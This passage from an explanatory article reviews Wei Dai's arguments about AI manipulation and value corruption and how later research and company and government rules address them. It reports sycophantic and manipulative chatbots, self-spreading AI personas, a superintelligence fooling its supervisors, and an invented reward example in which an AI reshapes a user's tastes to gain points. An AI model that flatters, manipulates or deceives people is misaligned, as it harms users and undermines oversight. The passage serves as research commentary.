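The two problems from 2018 thus share a single line in a long list. Dai said that some of the listed problems had become more legible over the years, and this seems to be true in part of manipulation. A company can now be moved to withdraw a model because of crude flattery, as happened with GPT-4o, but it has much less reason to act on a slow change of values that users welcome. Dai's argument therefore favours studying the slow change over obvious flattery, although the same researchers might study both.

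### A worked example

The following example is this reference's own. Researchers will solve a legible problem, L, in year 10 and an illegible problem, H, in year 12. Leaders deploy a powerful AI as soon as L is out of the way and ignore H. If *D* is the year of deployment and *T* the year in which researchers solve H, people live with H for

max(0, *T* − *D*) years.

With no extra work, this is 12 − 10 = 2 years. The table compares three ways of spending extra effort. Its last two columns instead assume that competition forces leaders to deploy in year 9, regardless of which problems remain unsolved.

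| Extra effort | Deployment, if leaders wait for legible problems | Years with H unsolved | Deployment forced in year 9: years with L unsolved | Deployment forced in year 9: years with H unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Solve L in year 8 | Year 8 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Solve H in year 10 | Year 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Make H legible | Year 12 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

If leaders wait for legible problems to be solved before deploying the AI, Dai is right, because solving L sooner doubles the time that people are exposed to H. Making H legible protects people as much as solving it early would, but everyone then waits two more years for any benefits from the AI.

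When competition sets the date, work on L becomes useful again, because people then spend one less year with L unsolved. Work on H is still more useful, because they spend two fewer years with H unsolved. But making H legible now helps only if it attracts more researchers to H or persuades the competitors to slow down together. A forced deadline therefore weakens Dai's case for explaining problems more than his case for solving neglected ones.

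The example treats a year with L as equally bad as a year with H, and assumes that a company would use a solution to H without recognizing the problem. It also assumes that a late solution still works, which is doubtful for value corruption because people whose values have already changed may not want the solution.

### Where the argument is vulnerable

Many commenters doubted that leaders would delay deployment at all. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies to deploy even if researchers had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. Dai replied that his argument still holds if one replaces "legible" problems with those that would actually delay deployment.

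This makes the argument valid but narrows its conclusion. Many legible problems don't delay anyone, and Dai's argument gives no reason to avoid working on those. A commenter used Carlsmith as an example, assuming that his job would be to improve Anthropic's model spec, the document that describes how its AI should behave. The commenter thought that without Carlsmith, the spec would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. If so, his work is like solving L under a fixed deadline. Anyone applying Dai's argument has to check, for each project, whether a company would have waited for it.

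The same commenter argued that the best time to work on a problem is probably when it is most legible, because researchers can then often demonstrate the failure in a test model and improve their remedies by trial and error. Dai had compared problems of equal tractability, but in practice legible problems are often more tractable. This argument is close to Shah's case for waiting, and it applies well to flattery, which researchers can now measure.

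Dai anticipated another objection, which he attributed to Christiano, that solving a legible problem may be a necessary step towards solving a less legible one. Suppose researchers must solve L before they can finish H, and H then takes two more years. If they solve L in year 8, they solve H in year 10, so people still live with H unsolved for two years. The extra work on L does no harm, and it helps if it also speeds up the remaining work on H. Dai responded by asking whether there were even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

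John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, agreed with much of Dai's conclusion but for a different reason. He worried that the methods people use to make progress on legible problems often make illegible problems worse, and didn't worry much that the progress would make leaders overconfident. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. He was also suspicious of any argument that people should avoid doing something good because others will respond badly. Dai replied that the familiar argument against making AI more capable has the same form, since a capable AI does harm only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it.

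For value corruption, Wentworth's worry has better evidence than Dai's. OpenAI's reward for thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, and in experiments by Marcus Williams and colleagues, safety training sometimes made manipulation harder to see. Wentworth's worry also doesn't depend on leaders being willing to wait. If the method that solves L in year 8 also delays the solution to H from year 12 to year 13, people live with H for an extra year even when competition fixes the deployment date.

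Some readers thought that Dai had only restated what safety researchers already did. One pointed to a 2023 talk in which Buck Shlegeris imagined a lab that was close to building a world-transforming AI and was handling alignment as sensibly as it could. He asked what technical research he could do now to improve that lab's plan. This is ordinary reasoning about replaceability, the idea that researchers should look for useful work that others wouldn't do in time. On this reading, the disagreement is about which problems leaders will notice by themselves. If a problem is going to become obvious before deployment anyway, researchers should spend their time preparing a solution and needn't try to convince anyone. Dai doubted that leaders would ever notice the philosophical problems unaided.

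A problem may also be illegible because it has little substance. In the discussion of Dai's list, a commenter argued that the longer people fail to explain clearly how a problem could lead to catastrophe, the less likely it is to do so, and suggested recording how much time researchers had spent trying. This seems a sensible test for the more esoteric problems on the list, as long as people have really tried. It is weaker evidence against the problem of manipulation, because Dai had already explained in his reply to Shah how that could lead to catastrophe, though his explanation was untested.

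### Whether research is the answer

Michael Dickens made a broader objection in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2025). Even if researchers solved alignment, problems such as misuse, the welfare of AIs and moral error would remain, and he argued that direct research won't solve them in time if powerful AI arrives within a decade. Some resemble philosophical problems on which people have made little progress in 300 years, and he didn't expect much in the next ten. There are also several of these problems, and failing to solve just one could be catastrophic.

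Dickens considered four alternatives. Researchers could look for approaches that help with all the problems at once, or society could pause AI development. Developers could build roughly human-level AIs and use them to work on the problems before going further. Or researchers could try to make a future superintelligence more likely to solve the problems itself. He preferred a pause, though he doubted it was achievable and wasn't sure it would help, since most people don't care about some of these problems. If H, in the worked example, wouldn't be solved until year 60, solving it two years sooner would hardly matter, and only a much later deployment would protect people.

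Dai reached a similar view in a post on *Wei Dai's Shortform*, where he wrote that defending people against AI manipulation may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take several decades or more. He wanted any new movement working on such problems to say early that these problems might be impossible to solve in time without a long pause. Otherwise, its members' jobs and status would come to depend on the solutions they were offering, making it harder for them to support a pause later. This was a stronger version of his 2018 request that researchers admit what their plans left out.

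Others think a pause would be worth much more later, once AI can help with the research. In comments from around early 2026, Dai replied that there could be more than one pause, and that an early one would set a precedent that made later ones easier. He also doubted that AI would help enough. Companies train AIs most easily on tasks with plenty of data or with feedback that is quick and easy to get, which philosophy lacks. As in 2018, he feared that AIs would speed up other things, including the manipulation of humans, much more than philosophy. They might set philosophy back by producing bad arguments that sound convincing.

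This is the best reply to people who hoped to leave human safety problems to future AIs, because those AIs may be unusually bad at solving them. But Dai also thought AI might instead speed up philosophy more than science, because waiting for experiments could slow down science but not philosophy or strategy. He wasn't sure what followed from this.

If people can't arrange a pause on their own, Dai would want good strategic advice from AI. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, posted on 3 February 2026, he suggested that AIs with better strategic judgment might realize that it was too dangerous for AIs to keep improving themselves, and help people arrange a pause. He thought this judgment might be easier to train than philosophical skill, because the goal is clearer and the judgment is closer to abilities AIs already learn. He warned that the plan could backfire if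 the AIs weren't aligned, since they would also be better at taking over.

Even if AIs were aligned, decision-makers would have to believe their advice, and Dai thought that a strategically competent AI could also help convince them. Decision-makers would then need a way to tell an AI's honest advice from manipulation, a defence that Dai had said in 2018 was hard to build.

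## What followed, and whether the problems are still neglected

In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai said that other approaches to AI safety needed to address the two problems but were not taking them into account. Eight years later, many researchers study manipulation by AI and several institutions have rules against it, but most of this work has no visible connection to the essay.

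### Influence on other researchers

The clearest case of influence came within weeks, when Richard Ngo published his six arguments for AI safety in January 2019 and told Dai that Dai's ideas were the main inspiration, though not the only one, for the argument about human safety. Ngo separated this argument from the one about people using AI carelessly or maliciously. In his example, a few especially kind and wise people run the whole world with an AI that obeys their practical commands but can't help them work out ethics. Ordinary carelessness and malice would no longer be a threat, but human safety problems would remain. Dai preferred to group the two arguments together, and said he had written mostly about long-term problems because people already widely recognized the short-term ones.

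After Rohin Shah talked about distributional shift in human values on a podcast, Dai asked whether he had done so before reading the essays. Shah said he had been applying the concept to everything since about May 2018, but that Dai's posts had made him readier to bring it up. He also recalled discussions at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley about whether people have adversarial examples, though usually in vision. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, said her theory already allowed for such failures of judgement, in the form of "corrupt states". Several people were therefore having the idea at about the same time, and Dai contributed partly by naming it and insisting on it.

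There are fewer signs of later follow-up. Dai's list of possible causes of disaster, *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, gained an entry in October 2020 on persuasion tools that ruin society's ability to work out what is true. On the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Dai said he would love to see research that developed the idea of human safety problems or gave evidence of how serious they were. Someone promised to look at the links he had given. The experiments on persuasion and sycophancy have since supplied some of the evidence he wanted, but they mostly respond to practical worries about chatbots and elections.

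Both forums where Dai posts have a tag for the subject. The AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page was still a stub in autumn 2025, with seven posts, four of them by Dai. LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* page had nearly 70 posts by the end of November 2025, but more than half had a score of 1 or lower, and some had little to do with his problems. The most popular by far was Adele Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI", with 702 points, compared with 107 for Dai's essay. Lopez described chatbot personas that got users to spread them, for example by posting text that would bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots. This looks much like accidental corruption, but the tag shows only that somebody noticed the resemblance, not where Lopez got the idea.

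The spread of Dai's 2025 vocabulary has been easier to trace. Twenty-eight posts and comments, some of them his own, had linked to *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* by May 2026. One was Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field. Arb Research wrote that it had tried to include illegible work but had mostly captured "legible work on legible problems".

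### Dai's own verdict

In November 2025 a reader of *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize* asked whether anyone outside the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had made progress on the listed problems. Dai replied that not much came to mind. Researchers around the Center on Long-Term Risk had worked on decision theory and on acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents that can't communicate but can reason about each other. Most of this work came after Dai had moved on to other topics, so he wasn't sure how much of it was progress. Paul Christiano had accepted some of Dai's criticisms of his approach to alignment and tried to address them, but Dai wasn't convinced that his solutions worked.

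Neither example is about protecting users' values. The question covered his whole list, which is mostly philosophy, so his answer is a poor measure of progress on manipulation. By then, Marcus Williams and colleagues had shown that training on user feedback could produce manipulative models, so part of the first problem was no longer a conjecture and researchers could reproduce it.

Dai cared more about whether company leaders, officials and voters had come to understand the problems than about progress, which he thought was the wrong measure. He said the main weakness of his approach was its limited reach beyond LessWrong, and he hoped someone better at public communication would take up the cause. When a reader suggested a book, Dai agreed that one as successful as *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller, could help a lot. He did not like the idea of writing it himself, so he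 planned to see how much of it a language model could write from his old posts and comments.

Another commenter argued that companies would reject solutions to these philosophical problems even if they had them, because a properly aligned AI would refuse profitable work such as filling the internet with low-quality text. The commenter proposed spreading power over AI more widely. Dai was unsure how much of the trouble came from conflicting interests and how much from mistakes, but he expected wider distribution to make almost every problem on his list worse, because the people who gained power would still have to compete. He also doubted that they would care more about philosophy than the head of an AI company does.

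The commenter has a point about manipulation. Users give higher ratings to chatbots that flatter them, so even a company that understood value corruption perfectly would get lower ratings for preventing it. Researchers face a milder form of this pressure. One researcher, who was writing short pieces about AI scaling, told Dai that they needed to produce legible research that a fair number of people found useful, and that the steady response made it easier to continue. A philosopher working on legitimate value change can expect a smaller audience.

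### Related work with other starting points

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues reached a similar worry by starting from institutions. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people lose some of the influence they had through wages, votes and personal choices. This can happen without any AI seizing power, and a loss of influence in one area can speed up losses in another, for example when companies use their wealth to change the law.

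In this argument, AIs affect human values through culture. If they produce most of what people read and watch, and keep many people company, they will help shape what people want. The argument doesn't depend on Dai's comparison between minds and machine learning systems, and it could hold even if individuals were fairly hard to manipulate. It also suggests a weakness in his 2018 account, which was mainly about what an AI does to its user or its owner's rivals. A culture could change through millions of small effects that no single user would notice.

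Neither argument explains which changes are bad. Nora Ammann, one of Kulveit's co-authors, had addressed that question in 2023 in a series of essays, *The Value Change Problem*. She argued that a change's legitimacy depends on how it comes about, particularly on how far the person can examine and direct the process. She warned that AI might cause illegitimate changes, or prevent legitimate ones by holding people to a simplified version of their present values. Dai's defender that blocks all outside messages would do the second.

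Micah Carroll and colleagues gave the question a mathematical form in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Textbook models give an AI a fixed rule for scoring each situation *s* and action *a*. In theirs, the score also depends on the person's current values, θ, which the AI's actions can change. A designer then has to decide which values count. Two of the possible totals are

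Σ *R*(θₜ, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) and Σ *R*(θ₀, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

The first evaluates each moment using the values the person holds at the time, and the second evaluates everything using the values they started with.

An invented example shows why the choice is hard. Someone gets 5 points a day from reading and 2 from an online game. The AI can spend one day, which yields no points, changing their tastes so that the game is worth 8 and reading only 1. Over ten days, leaving the person alone yields 10 × 5 = 50 points. Changing them yields 9 × 8 = 72 by the values they hold at the time, but 9 × 2 = 18 by the values they started with. So the first rule favors changing them, and the second forbids it. But the numbers could be the same if the AI gave them a taste for classical music instead and they were later grateful for it, and the second rule would forbid that too.

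Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining the AI's goal. Each either risked encouraging influence that people wouldn't want or made the AI too cautious to be useful. Dai had described the same dilemma informally in 2018. Their mathematical analysis gives less reason to hope that a simple change to the goal will remove it.

A third line of work tries to make people, or the AIs that advise them, better at reasoning. In 2025 the non-profit Future of Life Foundation ran a fellowship on AI for human reasoning. Other proposals would train AIs on difficult philosophical questions so that they don't first encounter them after release, or teach them to recognize topics where evidence is scarce and defer to humans. Some proponents credit Dai with long arguing that metaphilosophy matters, so he has had some influence on this work.

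Dai has become wary of trying to make AIs good at philosophy. A commenter on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* pointed out that the skills philosophy requires, such as reasoning precisely and noticing one's own confusion, would make an AI more capable at nearly everything. Dai agreed this was a major risk. He added that the attempt might fail in the time available, or might produce AIs that only appeared good at philosophy, which would make people feel safer than they were. He ranked this approach behind a pause in AI development.

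### What companies and governments forbid

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets out which capabilities would call for extra precautions. The September 2025 version added harmful manipulation, which applies to models so good at manipulation that someone could misuse them to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm. Because the company treats this as a form of misuse, the category covers deliberate corruption but not a model that changes its users' beliefs or behaviour by accident.

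OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion in April 2025 from its Preparedness Framework, which had tracked it since 2023 as one of four categories of serious risk. The company said that persuasion didn't meet its criteria for severe harm, and that it would rely on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Ten days later it released the GPT-4o update that flattered users. OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before releasing models, and in October 2025 it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. These later measures do cover unintended influence.

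Anthropic comes closest to addressing Dai's concern in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. Joe Carlsmith, whose move to the company had troubled Dai, helped write it. Under the constitution, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, it should treat that as a warning sign. It should also not encourage dependence on itself unless the person would endorse this on reflection, which is nearly the standard that defines value corruption. This rule applies even if no one meant to cause the dependence. But Claude has to guess what a person would endorse, which is hardest when that person's values are already changing.

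European law is stricter about visible harm. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques if these have the aim or effect of seriously distorting someone's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. Under the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended the harm, so the ban covers some accidents, though the word "purposefully" makes it unclear whether a technique that a model learned in training would count. The ban would probably not cover a slow change of values that users welcome, because it would be hard to identify either the distorted decision or the harm.

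The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must assess for their most advanced models. This risk mainly concerns the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among important decision-makers, which again fits Dai's second problem better than his first. Arb Research compares five large AI companies and lists at least the code's safety chapter among the obligations of four of them.

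### How much work each part receives

Arb Research's December 2025 survey is the most detailed count of the field. It is based on public information and about two hours of work per entry, so its estimates of staff numbers are rough.

| Research agenda | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Improving models by adjusting their outputs | more than 500 |
| Reverse engineering the insides of models | 100–200 |
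| Safeguards such as classifiers and monitors | more than 100 |
| Respecting the variety of human values ("Aligned to who?") | 5–15 |
| Aligning institutions and cultures as well as AIs ("Aligning what?") | 5–10 |
| Aligning AI to a social contract | 5–10 |
| Aligning AI to human practices | 5 |

The last four agendas are the closest to the theory of value change, and *Gradual Disempowerment* is listed under the first of them. Together they have 20 to 40 staff, at most 8% of the number in the top row. These figures overstate the effort, because some people work on more than one of the four and much of the work concerns other questions, such as how to represent different cultures fairly.

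The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, also sorts agendas by the problem they address. Twenty-six address the danger that a superintelligence could fool its human supervisors, who are Christiano's trainers, not the users in Dai's essay. Only three address the problem closest to Dai's starting point, that humanlike minds are not necessarily safe. One of those three removes dangerous knowledge from models, which does not address a user's values.

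Measuring persuasion is no longer neglected, although it looks neglected in *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*. One page of that survey sorts 183 entries on evaluating AI under twelve headings, none of them for persuasion. Manipulation comes under deception, which has 13 papers, and sycophancy under a miscellaneous heading, which has 20, while self-replication has its own heading with three papers. But the survey leaves out misuse and policy, and it appeared before the large persuasion experiments of 2026. Research that tracks people's values over years is still neglected. It would fit in the section on assessing the downstream impact of AI in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

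Some of the 500 or more people in the table's top row work on training models not to manipulate, but nobody has published how many. Arb Research puts both Williams's study of manipulation and a Google DeepMind paper on reducing sycophancy in that row. This part of the problem probably depends least on outside researchers, at least for flattery that embarrasses companies.

Tools that defend users are more neglected. The safeguards in the table mostly stop people from misusing a model or attackers from hijacking it, and few protect users from the model itself. Researchers have tested warnings and disclosure cards, but there is no count of the people working on such defences or the money funding them, and Arb Research's survey excludes most work on making society more resilient.

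The theory of legitimate value change is the most neglected part, and both training and defensive tools depend on it. But neglect alone doesn't make working on the theory a good career choice. Dai drew up a list of problems for philosophers in 2019. When another researcher raised the difficulty of those problems in 2025, Dai agreed that many were very hard and probably not the most valuable thing for an individual to work on next.
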